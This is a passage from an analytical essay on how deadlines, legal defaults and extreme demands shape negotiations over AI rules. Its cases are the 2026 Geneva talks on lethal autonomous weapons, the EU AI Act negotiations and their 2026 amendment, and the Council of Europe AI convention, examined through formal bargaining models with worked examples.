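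That result establishes the pattern but does not show that the subjects waited for strategic reasons. Uri Gneezy, Ernan Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a Deadline*, used a game in which a deadline should shift power from the responder to the proposer. After a refusal, the proposer may make another offer, but only one that is better for the responder. With no time limit, a rational responder keeps refusing until the proposer has almost nothing left to give. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until there is time for just one offer, which is then an ordinary ultimatum. The subjects' divisions were less extreme than predicted, as is normal in such experiments.

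Time pressure also affects how people bargain. Matthias Sutter, Martin Kocher and Sabine Strauß (2003) gave responders in an ultimatum game either 10 or 100 seconds to answer. Those with 10 seconds rejected more offers at first, but the difference disappeared as they gained experience. In *Bargaining under Time Pressure from Deadlines*, Emin Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019) let pairs bargain freely under different time limits. More pairs failed to agree under tighter limits, but the average division hardly changed.

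A short deadline can favour the side that works faster, cares less about failure, or knows something about the deadline that the other doesn't, but it favours neither side by itself. Keeping a deadline secret can also backfire. In *The Unexpected Benefits of Final Deadlines in Negotiation*, Don Moore (2004) found that negotiators expected to do worse if they revealed their own deadline, but they did better because opponents who knew about it conceded faster.

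### From students to states

The percentages from these experiments probably do not carry over to diplomacy, although the choice between answering now and waiting does. Most of the experiments involve two students bargaining over one sum of money before a fixed deadline. Diplomats bargain over many linked passages on behalf of governments that must approve the result, and they will meet again. They may also have years of practice, which matters if the effect of haste on refusals fades with experience.

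Marco Pinfari's *Time to Agree* (2011) compares several dozen episodes of peace talks in civil wars and territorial disputes to find which combinations of conditions went with broad, lasting agreements. The effect of time pressure depended on the setting, and in complex negotiations the successful combinations often included low time pressure. This is evidence against the common belief among mediators that a firm deadline helps negotiators focus. It does not prove that deadlines do harm, since a mediator may set one because the talks are already going badly.

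Diplomatic deadlines are also softer than laboratory ones. Delegates can agree to "stop the clock", a fiction under which the official day lasts until the work is done. Governments can also renew a mandate that has run out. Both remedies need agreement, however, and a government that gains from the pressure has little reason to relieve it. (A deadline set by law, after which rules apply automatically, is a different matter.)

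### The last week in Geneva

The CCW experts had a real deadline because their mandate ended with the session of 31 August to 4 September 2026. In March, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had already described the talks as entering a crucial phase. By September the group had spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years, and it needed to adopt a report by consensus.

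On Thursday morning the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft and told the delegations they had a day and a half left. According to the United Nations transcript, fifteen of them gave first reactions before lunch. Most said they could accept the draft or something very close to it. South Korea's delegate thought the group had already reached agreement. Switzerland called the draft a minimum and warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package, and Belgium said much the same.

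The two exceptions, Russia and the United States, spoke last. Russia welcomed the draft but wanted more "fine-tuning" and said it had not had time to study some of the new wording. The United States said the main remaining work was to make sure the text stated the law correctly, and called this "a technical exercise". In den Bosch, himself a lawyer, agreed that they had to get the law right but cautioned against too much zeal.

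The chair had already made one large cut himself, removing a paragraph from an earlier draft. According to Austria, the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in it because the word belongs in treaties, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the cut but did not try to restore the paragraph.

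Le Poidevin reported that by Friday the two powers had proposed late changes and deletions, and that diplomats doubted the group would agree at all. One feared that the talks would run out of time without a deal, even after provisions discussed over several years had been dropped. Washington had also formally approached at least six governments to win support for its position.

*The Washington Post* later reconstructed the final day from documents and interviews with three people familiar with the closed talks. According to IANS's retelling, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document after the UN cameras were off and civil society observers had been made to leave. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. One of the newspaper's sources called the process death by a thousand paper cuts. UNIAN's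 retelling, *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), adds that smaller delegations could not keep up with the speed of the changes.

The group returned briefly to formal session that afternoon. In den Bosch read out how delegations understood the paragraph describing what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. He then stopped the clock until 7.30 pm, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, but the official adoption date is 4 September, presumably because of the stopped clock. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on Saturday, before the text was public.

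### What went and what stayed

The newspaper and Human Rights Watch describe overlapping but different losses. Several governments listed their own losses the following week at a meeting to prepare for the November conference, according to a United Nations transcript. Some of the cuts came before the final day, so the table lists each account's claims separately from its evidence about timing.

| What the report lost | Who described the loss | Evidence on timing |
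|---|---|---|
| Predictable and reliable operation | The newspaper, via IANS; Human Rights Watch; Brazil; Ireland | Final day, according to the newspaper; on Thursday Armenia still welcomed a safeguard on reliability |
| Ethical considerations | The newspaper; Human Rights Watch; Ireland | Final day, according to the newspaper |
| Human review of targets identified by AI before an attack | The newspaper | Final day |
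| Traceability (being able to reconstruct what a system did) | Human Rights Watch; Brazil; Ireland | During the final deliberations, according to Ireland |
| Explainability (being able to say why it did so) | Human Rights Watch; Norway | Not stated |
| New legal review after a system is modified | Ireland | During the final deliberations |
| Human approval of important changes to a system's mission or targets | Norway | Not stated |
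| A ban on weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate or limit | Brazil | Not stated |
| References to design and development | Human Rights Watch | Not stated; the paragraph covering manufacturing had gone by Thursday morning |
| References to international law as a whole, narrowed to the law of armed conflict | Human Rights Watch | Not stated |

These accounts support each other fairly well. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, and Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but the governments had no obvious reason to invent losses in a report they had just accepted. Brazil said that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every previous version of the rolling text. Austria complained of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought at the last minute.

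The report still contains a good deal. It says that compliance with the law requires control and human judgment, that people cannot transfer accountability to a machine, and that states should take measures to reduce risk, including the risk of bias. It also describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, which the group had failed to agree on for years. The description is based on what a system can do. The chair explained on Friday that it does not depend on what the system was designed for, so a government can't escape it by pointing to a harmless original purpose.

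The text kept more of its general principles than of the practical measures for applying them. For example, it retains human judgment and control but no longer requires a person to review the targets that an AI system has picked. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the lack of specific operational guidance a missed opportunity. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that the text had been "substantially diluted in the last hours", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026).

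### The American and Russian reasons

Neither foreign ministry answered the newspaper's questions, but both governments had explained their general positions. Washington holds that the law of armed conflict already provides a framework, and it prefers something closer to guidelines than to a treaty. On Thursday its delegate had stressed that countries belong to different treaties, which was a real legal difficulty. For instance, the duty to review new weapons appears in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified.

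Words such as "predictable" were also disputed. The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard certain terms in the draft as agreed terms of the law of armed conflict. That was a fair reason to remove them if the group was restating existing law. But Pakistan had argued in March that the group should judge safeguards by whether they met the challenges of this century, not by whether the words were already in the law (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The two sides disagreed about the document's purpose, and more drafting time would not have settled that.

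Russia was more open about its opposition to new rules. At the preparatory meeting, it said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons had big advantages in complying with the law. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to choose the form. This explains why Russia would remove specific duties but keep the principle of human control.

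The United States delegate gave a further explanation for the gaps, saying the group "did not have enough time" to reach consensus on how existing law applies to these weapons or on when modified systems need a new review. Norway, which wanted a stronger text, also said that some measures had not matured in time. This explanation is more innocent than Austria's, and each may be true of different passages.

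On Friday afternoon, Turkey said it was ready to join the consensus without a deletion, and it put its interpretation of the draft on record. In its view, paragraphs containing "must" only reflected duties that each state already had, and references to control and human judgment created no new standard. Such a statement takes a few minutes, needs nobody's approval, and leaves the text unchanged for those who interpret it differently.

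### What the deadline added to the veto

Two governments could remove wording that most others accepted because the consensus rule gave every party a veto. Human Rights Watch reports that 70 of the 128 parties supported moving to negotiations. Under majority voting, the two governments would have had to find allies for each deletion, though they might have found some, since a state can favour negotiations without liking every paragraph.

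The veto also had an effect long before the last night. In March the United States had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The chair's deletion on Thursday morning, with more than a day left, was also a response to objections. A diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over six months, so at least some of the Friday demands were probably not surprises that Washington had held back.

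The deadline better explains why the others gave way so fast. With another month, they could have consulted their capitals and asked for something in return for each deletion, and a delegation of three could have read what a delegation with ten lawyers proposed. They had a few hours, and the alternative to accepting the deletions was to end a three-year mandate with no agreed text. The parties extended the work in November, but nobody could count on that in September, and governments that wanted a treaty needed the report as a basis for one.

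Failure would probably have hurt the opponents of a treaty too, but less. The United States and Russia both wanted the subject to stay in the CCW, where each has a veto. Russia said that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive, and a collapse would have strengthened the case for moving it. That may be why they spent 15 hours editing the report instead of blocking it.

They may also have felt pressure from the deadline. The adopted report requires "control and human judgment". The United States had rejected "human control" six months earlier, but it praised the paragraphs containing the new phrase the following week. The difference between the two phrases may have mattered to American lawyers. Still, Washington accepted the word "control", which it had resisted in the spring, and its opponents can use that word in the next draft.

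## When the law supplies a default: the European Union's AI Act talks

If the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had missed their September 2026 deadline, states would have stayed as free to build the weapons as before. The European Union's talks on changing its AI Act, held that spring, had the opposite default. Unless a new law took effect by 2 August, strict rules would start to apply to companies, whether or not anyone was ready. A deadline puts the most pressure on the party that would lose most if it passed without a deal, so the two deadlines put pressure on different parties, although both led to agreements in the middle of the night.

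A legal default also makes a threat easier to believe. A negotiator who rejects an offer as a date set in law approaches is more credible than one who threatens to walk out, because the damage will follow without any further decision.

### The agenda-setter model

The standard model of bargaining against a default comes from American school budgets. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, imagined an official who proposes a level of spending that residents accept or reject in a single vote. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law, which the official cannot change. The official wants to spend as much as possible and can use the fallback as a threat. They wrote that "the worse the status quo, the greater this threat", so voters who would otherwise have no money for schools may approve far more than they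 would like.

The same reasoning applies to any final offer. Suppose a law can fall anywhere on a line. The proposer's ideal is 0, the other side's is 4, and each cares only about how far the result is from its ideal. If the default is 10, refusing leaves the other side 6 away from its ideal, while accepting 0 leaves it only 4 away, so it accepts and the proposer gets its ideal. If the default is 5, refusing leaves the other side only 1 away, so it accepts nothing below 3.

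| Default | What the other side accepts | What the proposer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 to 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 to 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 to 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 to 5 | 3 |
| 4 | Only 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 2 (the default stays) |

A default of 10 is even worse for the proposer than for the other side, but that doesn't weaken the proposer in this model, because the other side cannot make a counter-offer that exploits the proposer's fear of it.

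A 1987 change to Oregon's school budget rules provided a test. Before then, school districts often had a fallback of zero or close to it, under a legal formula that started from what each district had spent around 1916. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this safety net sharply limited officials' ability to get large budgets approved by threatening voters with the alternative.

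The result depends on having one proposer and one vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) lets the proposer make further proposals, each put against whatever the last vote left in place. For many kinds of policy, the proposer then gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial default was. In *The Setter Model* (2012), Rosenthal himself remarked that the original model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The main difficulty in applying it to the EU is that nobody has a monopoly on proposals once negotiations begin.

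### The 2023 marathon

The EU settles most contested laws in a trilogue, a closed negotiation between the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states) and the Commission, the EU's executive. Parliament and the Council must then each approve the result.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. By late 2023, Parliament and the Council were trying to finish before the European elections of June 2024, because a new Parliament and Commission could demand more changes and stall the work, as Fortune (2023) reported. No law set that deadline, and the default if they failed to agree was no AI Act.

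The hardest late dispute was over foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build other products. In November, members of Parliament walked out of a meeting after governments asked to exempt these models, according to IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation*. France, Germany and Italy then circulated a joint paper that opposed statutory rules for the models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). The codes would carry no sanctions at first, Euractiv (2023) reported. The demand came almost a year after the Council had adopted its negotiating position. It angered lawmakers and threatened to derail the law, according to Euronews (2023).

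The demand was also serious, because the three countries hold nearly half of the EU's population and could have formed a blocking minority in the Council with one more government.

The final trilogue began at three in the afternoon on Wednesday 6 December and broke off 22 hours later. By then the negotiators had dealt with foundation models, according to Agence Europe. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* quotes one person in the room, who told Reuters, "We are exhausted. We cannot go on like that." The negotiators came back on Friday to argue about police use of facial recognition and similar technology, and reached a deal that night. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, put the total at 37 hours in *The European AI Act is here!* (2023).

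The three governments mostly lost on foundation models. According to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary from the Greek copyright office (OPI), the deal required general-purpose systems to meet transparency duties that Parliament had proposed, including technical documentation. Codes survived only as one way for a company to show that it meets its binding duties. Parliament compromised on policing. It had wanted to ban identifying people remotely by their faces or other features, but governments won exemptions for serious crimes such as terrorism (NPR, 2023).

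Parliament wanted the stricter law, so it had more reason than the governments to fear ending up with no Act. Its retreat on policing fits the model, but its success on foundation models fits only if the three governments also disliked the prospect of no Act. They probably did, since they had objected to only one part of it, and without the Act companies could have faced different AI laws in different member states.

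### A start date that nobody was ready for

Most of the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring, education and border control, were to start on 2 August 2026. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as machines and medical devices, were to start in August 2027. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply would not be complete until late 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached*, and some countries had not yet set up the bodies that would enforce the rules.

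In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay and other changes in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The delay itself drew little argument. In March 2026 Parliament voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council adopted a position with broadly the same dates that month.

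The two sides disagreed about products that already had their own safety rules, which the Act divides into two groups. Manufacturers of Section A products, which include machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk duties on top of the existing rules. Most of the Act does not apply directly to Section B products, and the EU is supposed to write similar requirements into the law for each sector. Parliament's centre-right majority wanted to move twelve sectors from Section A to Section B.

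Germany led a group of governments that wanted the same thing. Its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had promised business leaders to free industrial AI from what he called a "regulatory straightjacket". DigitalEurope, an industry association, estimated the unnecessary compliance costs at up to 31 billion euros. Brando Benifei, a centre-left Italian member of Parliament, warned that the move would break the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics" (Bracy, *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*).

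Neither the Council as a whole nor the Commission supported the move, and Parliament's own lead negotiators were divided over it. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, pushed for it. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, saw the case for removing overlaps but warned that the result could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying", Casovan reported in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*.

On 28 April the negotiators met for what was supposed to be the last time. They gave up at around two in the morning, after 12 hours of talks. Kokalari said the Council had to show that it was serious about cutting bureaucracy. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who opposed the exemptions, said that Big Tech was "probably popping champagne" while European companies that had prepared faced "regulatory chaos", according to The Indian Express. Strikingly, although she defended strict rules, she did not welcome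 the prospect of their applying in August.

The August date could serve as leverage because the bill tied a delay both sides wanted to exemptions they disputed. A short law containing only the new dates would have removed that leverage. The EU had already made a similar split when it took the AI changes out of a larger package on privacy and data so that they could pass in time, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

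### The deal of 7 May

The negotiators met again and reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May, after nine hours of talks. Only machinery moved to Section B. Kokalari said Parliament had asked for twelve sectors and that she was "disappointed that Member States did not share our ambitions" (Dell'Omodarme, 2026, *Parliament and the Council reach agreement on the amendment*).

The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), confirms that outcome and the new start dates of December 2027 and August 2028. Machinery will still face AI requirements, because the Commission must write equivalent ones into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the sectors that stayed in Section A, the Commission must identify by August 2027 where existing rules already give equal protection, and it can limit the Act's duties there. Supporters of the exemptions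 can therefore still win some relief, sector by sector, but only where the overall level of protection stays the same.

Parliament did better with another provision, which bans AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed the ban. Parliament's liberal group put it forward, according to Renew Europe's *AI omnibus deal puts an end to nudifiers* (2026), and the Council accepted it.

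Parliament approved the deal in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The Council adopted it on 29 June, as the Council of the EU's *Timeline* records. The regulation appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, six days before the deadline.

The formal steps after the 7 May deal took 81 days, so the real deadline for a deal was in the middle of May. If the negotiators had agreed a week later and the steps had taken just as long, the law would have taken effect on 3 August, a day too late. Parliament and the Council could perhaps have moved faster, but the negotiators still had much less time than the nearly three months left before 2 August.

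### Who feared the default, and who gave way

The side that wanted the lightest rules gave up eleven of its twelve sectors. That is roughly what one would expect if it also feared the August date most, since the businesses it was trying to relieve would have faced duties if the talks had failed.

The agenda-setter model makes a more specific prediction, but it is harder to reconcile with the outcome. Let 0 stand for moving all twelve sectors, 4 for moving hardly any, and 10 for the full duties in August. These positions are invented, but their order is right for the two camps. If Parliament's majority could have made a final offer, the Council should have accepted 0. If the Council could have made it, Parliament's majority should have accepted 4, which is much closer to its ideal than 10. The result was close to 4, which fits the model if the Council made the final offer, but nothing in the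 trilogue procedure gives it that power. The default was so bad for both sides that the model can explain why they settled, but it explains the terms much less well.

The balance of votes may explain the terms better than the August date does. Germany and its allies could not get the Council to support the wider exemptions, and some members of Parliament opposed them too. After the April failure, there was talk of an "alternative majority" in Parliament that could pass a narrower bill without the right's votes. Kokalari's side might have given way for these reasons even if the August date had been a year away.

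The date still seems to have affected the timing. The deal came eight days after the breakdown, and Bracy, in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, attributes significant pressure to the date. But it put less pressure on makers of machines and medical devices, who had until August 2027 under the old law. Companies using AI in hiring or education would have suffered first if the talks had failed. This may be one reason the industrial camp was able to hold out in April.

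The default was probably also a weaker threat than it looked on paper. Joerg Heidrich, a German IT lawyer, considered the August date practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. In a country with no authority in place to enforce the rules, a company that missed the date would have been breaking the law but might not have been penalized quickly. Abstentions rose from 23 in Parliament's first vote to 174 in its second, in June. Some of those members may have disliked the compromise but not enough to risk the August default, though they could equally have had other reasons.

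### When the default is no rules

In most international talks on AI, everyone is free to carry on as before if the talks fail. On a scale where a state that wants no new rules is at 0 and the supporters of a treaty are at 4, the default is 0. The reluctant state already has its ideal, so it will accept nothing else. The supporters can set a deadline, but they lose if it passes without agreement. Russia and the United States were close to the reluctant state's position in Geneva, except that they wanted to keep the subject in the CCW.

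The 2023 talks show that strict rules can survive even when failure to agree would mean no law at all. Parliament won binding duties on foundation models because the governments that disliked those duties wanted other parts of the Act and could not block it alone. In a consensus forum, by contrast, a single reluctant state can block an agreement without allies, and it may want nothing else from the text.

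One weakness of a strict default is that legislators can move it. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". The next default date is 2 December 2027, and legislators have already used late standards to justify one postponement. Under the regulation, the Commission is to have guidance and standards ready in time "to avoid further delays", but there is no penalty if they are late again. States could write a default into an AI treaty and make it harder to change, but those that feared the default would have good reason to refuse the clause.

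## Extreme demands and the choice of words

A government with neither a deadline nor a legal default on its side can still try to improve a deal by asking for more than it expects to get. In treaty talks, it can do this by proposing maximal wording, the strongest language for or against restrictions that it could hope to see adopted.

| Purpose | Invented example | What the delegation hopes for |
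|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | "States shall conclude a legally binding instrument by 2028" | Later drafts keep the binding treaty and the argument moves to the date |
| Trading | "in accordance with all international law" | Others pay for its removal, perhaps with a paragraph on testing |
| Showing stubbornness | "States shall prohibit autonomous weapons", unchanged at every session | Others stop expecting it to settle for regulation |
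| Wrecking | "States shall prohibit all military uses of AI", from a government that wants no treaty | Others refuse the text and take the blame |

These phrases have legal effects. A state breaks the law if it ignores a "legally binding" text, but suffers only embarrassment if it ignores a declaration. "All international law" includes human rights law, which also governs police work in peacetime. The CCW experts' report of September 2026 narrowed such references to the law of armed conflict. A weapon is still allowed on certain conditions if a text "regulates" it rather than "prohibits" it.

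A demand is useful for trading only if others believe that the government making it wants it. Suppose government A values the words "all international law" at 1 unit, and government B would concede up to 4 units to remove them. B will offer slightly more than 1 if it knows A's valuation, but will expect to need more than 3 if it thinks A values the words at 3. Delegations therefore have reason to defend the phrases they plan to drop as fiercely as the ones they need, which makes it hard for a chair to find out what each delegation wants.

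### First offers as anchors

Anchoring means that people's judgments tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. *First Offers as Anchors* (Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler, 2001) found that whichever side made the first offer in a simulated negotiation tended to get the better price. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on its opponent's alternatives to a deal or on its own target. *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (Dan Orr and Chris Guthrie, 2006) pooled earlier negotiation experiments and found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening number and the result. The effect was weaker when negotiators were experienced or had more information.

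Anchoring has replicated unusually well. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated four anchoring questions, including one about the height of Mount Everest, in a project with 36 samples and more than 6,000 participants. All four effects appeared, and they were larger than in the original study. But those questions asked people to estimate facts. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated a well-known experiment on whether an arbitrary number changes the payment people want for putting up with an unpleasant noise, and found a much weaker effect than the original had. A foreign ministry deciding which terms it can accept is probably more like someone setting that payment than someone estimating a fact.

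Very high opening demands can also end talks. Martin Schweinsberg and colleagues (2012) found in *Starting High and Ending with Nothing* that extreme first offers offended their recipients, and that negotiators with little power were especially likely to walk away.

Much of this may not apply to treaty texts. Negotiators can settle on a midpoint between two prices, but not between "shall" and "should". Delegates to treaty talks also arrive with instructions and usually know each other's positions. The most likely anchor in these talks is the chair's draft.

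### The price of a greedy demand

The theory of stubbornness is better developed. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two parties dividing a surplus, either of which may be stubborn. A stubborn party always demands the same share, accepts any offer at least as good and refuses everything else. Flexible parties imitate stubborn ones, as they do in Fanning's later model. Once a party shows that it is flexible, it does best to accept the other side's demand at once, so after the opening demands each party in effect either holds out or concedes completely. The result is a war of attrition, in which both sides endure delay until one gives in and the other gets the share it demanded.

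Call the demands a₁ and a₂, which add up to more than 1. If party 2 concedes now, it gets 1 − a₁. Waiting costs it r₂(1 − a₁) per unit of time, where r₂ is its discount rate, the speed at which a delayed gain loses value. If party 1 concedes first, party 2 gets a₂ instead, a gain of a₁ + a₂ − 1. Party 2 is willing either to wait or to concede only if party 1's rate of concession exactly balances the cost and the gain. In general, party i concedes at the rate

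r_j(1 − a_i)/(a_i + a_j − 1),

where r_j is the other side's discount rate.

Suppose party 1 demands 70 per cent and party 2 demands 60 per cent. Both have a discount rate of 1, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being unyielding. Party 1 then concedes at a rate of 0.3/0.3 = 1, and party 2 at 0.4/0.3 = 1.33.

A flexible party 2 concedes at a faster rate than a flexible party 1, so holding out makes party 2's refusal believable sooner. If neither party conceded at the start, party 2 would be certain to be unyielding if it was still holding out after 2.25 units of time, but party 1 would have to hold out for 3 units. That can't be an equilibrium, because a flexible party 1 would not keep holding out against an opponent that was certain never to yield.

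To catch up, party 1 therefore has to give in at once with some probability. The formula in Levin's lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006) puts that probability at 1 − 0.05^0.25, or about 0.53. If party 1 does not give in at once, the chance that it is unyielding rises from 5 per cent to about 11 per cent, and both parties then reach certainty at 2.25.

In the next table, party 1's demand varies while party 2 keeps asking for 60 per cent. The last two columns show what a flexible party can expect, as a percentage of the surplus.

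| Party 1 demands | Who may give in at once | Party 1 expects | Party 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Party 2, with probability 0.45 | 45 | 50 |
| 60 | Neither | 40 | 40 |
| 70 | Party 1, with probability 0.53 | 40 | 46 |
| 90 | Party 1, with probability 0.89 | 40 | 55 |

Party 1 does best with the modest demand. If it asks for 60 or more, it expects only the 40 it could have got by accepting party 2's terms on the first day. Raising its demand from 60 to 90 helps only party 2. A greedy demand leaves party 2 with little to lose by waiting.

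The table assumes that a party is equally likely to be unyielding whatever it demands, but the result changes greatly if one side has a known constraint. If party 1 demands 70 and has a 20 per cent chance of being unable to yield, perhaps because of its legislature, party 2 becomes the weaker side and gives in at once with probability 0.57. Party 1 can then expect 57 per cent of the surplus. An extreme demand can therefore help the party making it if others have good reason to think that party cannot back down.

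Patience affects how long the struggle can last. If both parties discount the future by only 10 per cent a year, the chance that party 1 gives in at once is still 0.53, but the struggle can last more than 22 years. As the chance of meeting an unyielding type shrinks toward zero, delay disappears and each side's share becomes inversely proportional to its discount rate, so two equally patient parties get half each.

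*Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer, 2015) tested the model by adding obstinate bargainers to a laboratory game. Subjects imitated the obstinate types, as the model predicts, but they made aggressive demands too often and held out longer than they should have. If diplomats make the same mistakes, extreme wording will be more common than its results justify, and talks will take longer than the model predicts.

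### Wording meant to fail

A wrecking amendment is a change intended to make the whole text unacceptable. The textbook case comes from the US Congress. In 1956 Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from Harlem, proposed amending a school construction bill to deny money to segregated schools. Powell sincerely wanted the change, but many Republicans who opposed federal aid voted for his amendment and then against the amended bill. Southern Democrats could no longer support the bill, and it failed. Scholars have since questioned whether it would have passed without the amendment, and John Wilkerson (1999), in *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, found that successful cases are very rare.

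A government in a consensus forum can block a text simply by objecting, but making a demand that others are bound to refuse can shift the blame to them. John Spanier and Joseph Nogee argued in *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962) that American and Soviet disarmament plans usually contained a "joker", a clause that the other side was bound to refuse. Each government could then claim to support disarmament and accuse its rival of obstructing it.

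When a proposal seems designed to be refused, other delegations can test it by accepting it. In 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment of new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all its own missiles of that kind. Many critics thought he had designed the offer to be refused, and the Soviet Union did refuse it. Six years later, under Mikhail Gorbachev, it agreed to abolish the whole class of missiles. A proposal that seems designed to be refused can therefore become a treaty if the other government changes its mind.

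### Private companies and the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In 2022 it set up a committee to write the first binding international treaty on AI. The European Commission negotiated for the EU's members. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part as observers without a vote.

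The hardest dispute was over private companies. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which is based partly on interviews with participants, the Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default but let states opt out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf, and states could opt in to covering other companies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position.

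A draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December shows how far apart the delegations still were. It had three versions of the article on scope:

- Option A applied the treaty to all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, without distinguishing public from private.
- Option B applied it fully to public authorities and required each state to "take appropriate steps" about private entities.
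- Option C began as broadly as A, but a linked clause required states only to "address progressively" the risks from private entities.

The talks then stalled at a meeting in January 2024, when the committee had until March to finish. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. The Commission opposed exempting companies. A proposed compromise would have let states exempt them from some duties for a limited time, but it was left out of the final text, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2024). When diplomats met in Strasbourg in March for the last round, CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* described the treaty as close to collapse.

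The article on scope in the final text of the Council of Europe's AI convention has two parts. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For all other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's own obligations or by taking other measures.

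The compromise was mostly an American victory. Its structure is close to Option B, and the verb "address" also appears in the clause attached to Option C, where "progressively" had weakened it. Negotiators therefore already had the elements of the compromise in December, before the threats and the near collapse. Hoxtell credits the Commission's resistance with keeping companies from dropping out of the treaty entirely, and with the duty to declare.

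### Why Europe gave way

The United States had no vote, and the Europeans could have adopted a stronger treaty without it. They gave way partly because the concession would change little at home. The EU was about to adopt its AI Act, which covers companies, and the convention could not weaken it. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many EU governments, including France and Germany, cared more about attracting a wide range of signatories than about an ambitious text.

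American negotiators said the United States could sign only with an opt-in, and this was also easy to believe. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and President Biden's executive order on the subject applied largely to federal agencies. In Abreu and Gul's terms, the other parties had good reason to think the United States was an unyielding type.

The two sides reversed positions on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, so that governments that abuse human rights could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate from EU member states to agree, since they had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act. This time the United States gave way, and the treaty exempts national security. On both questions, the side with a fixed legal position at home got the narrower scope it wanted. The two sides may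 have traded one exemption for the other, but Hoxtell does not report this.

### What the wording cost

According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), a party to the convention may rely on existing laws to meet its duty regarding private companies, and its measures may include guidance with no legal force. A government with no AI law can therefore join without imposing any new legal duty on its companies, although it must describe its approach publicly.

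Before the treaty was adopted, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) unanimously called the separate treatment of the private sector "a significant loophole", pointing out that private entities develop and use many AI systems. Campaigners had made the same argument in ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*. Hoxtell notes that companies' attendance at the committee's meetings fell considerably after a July 2023 draft, because they expected little trouble from it.

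The wording on bans also weakened. The December draft would have required states to put in place "mechanisms for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI incompatible with human rights. The final treaty requires each state only to "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban. Campaign groups that had asked for outright prohibitions won some of their lesser requests, including compulsory assessments of an AI system's effects on human rights. Hoxtell attributes these gains partly to the groups' arguments, but it is less clear whether asking for prohibitions helped.

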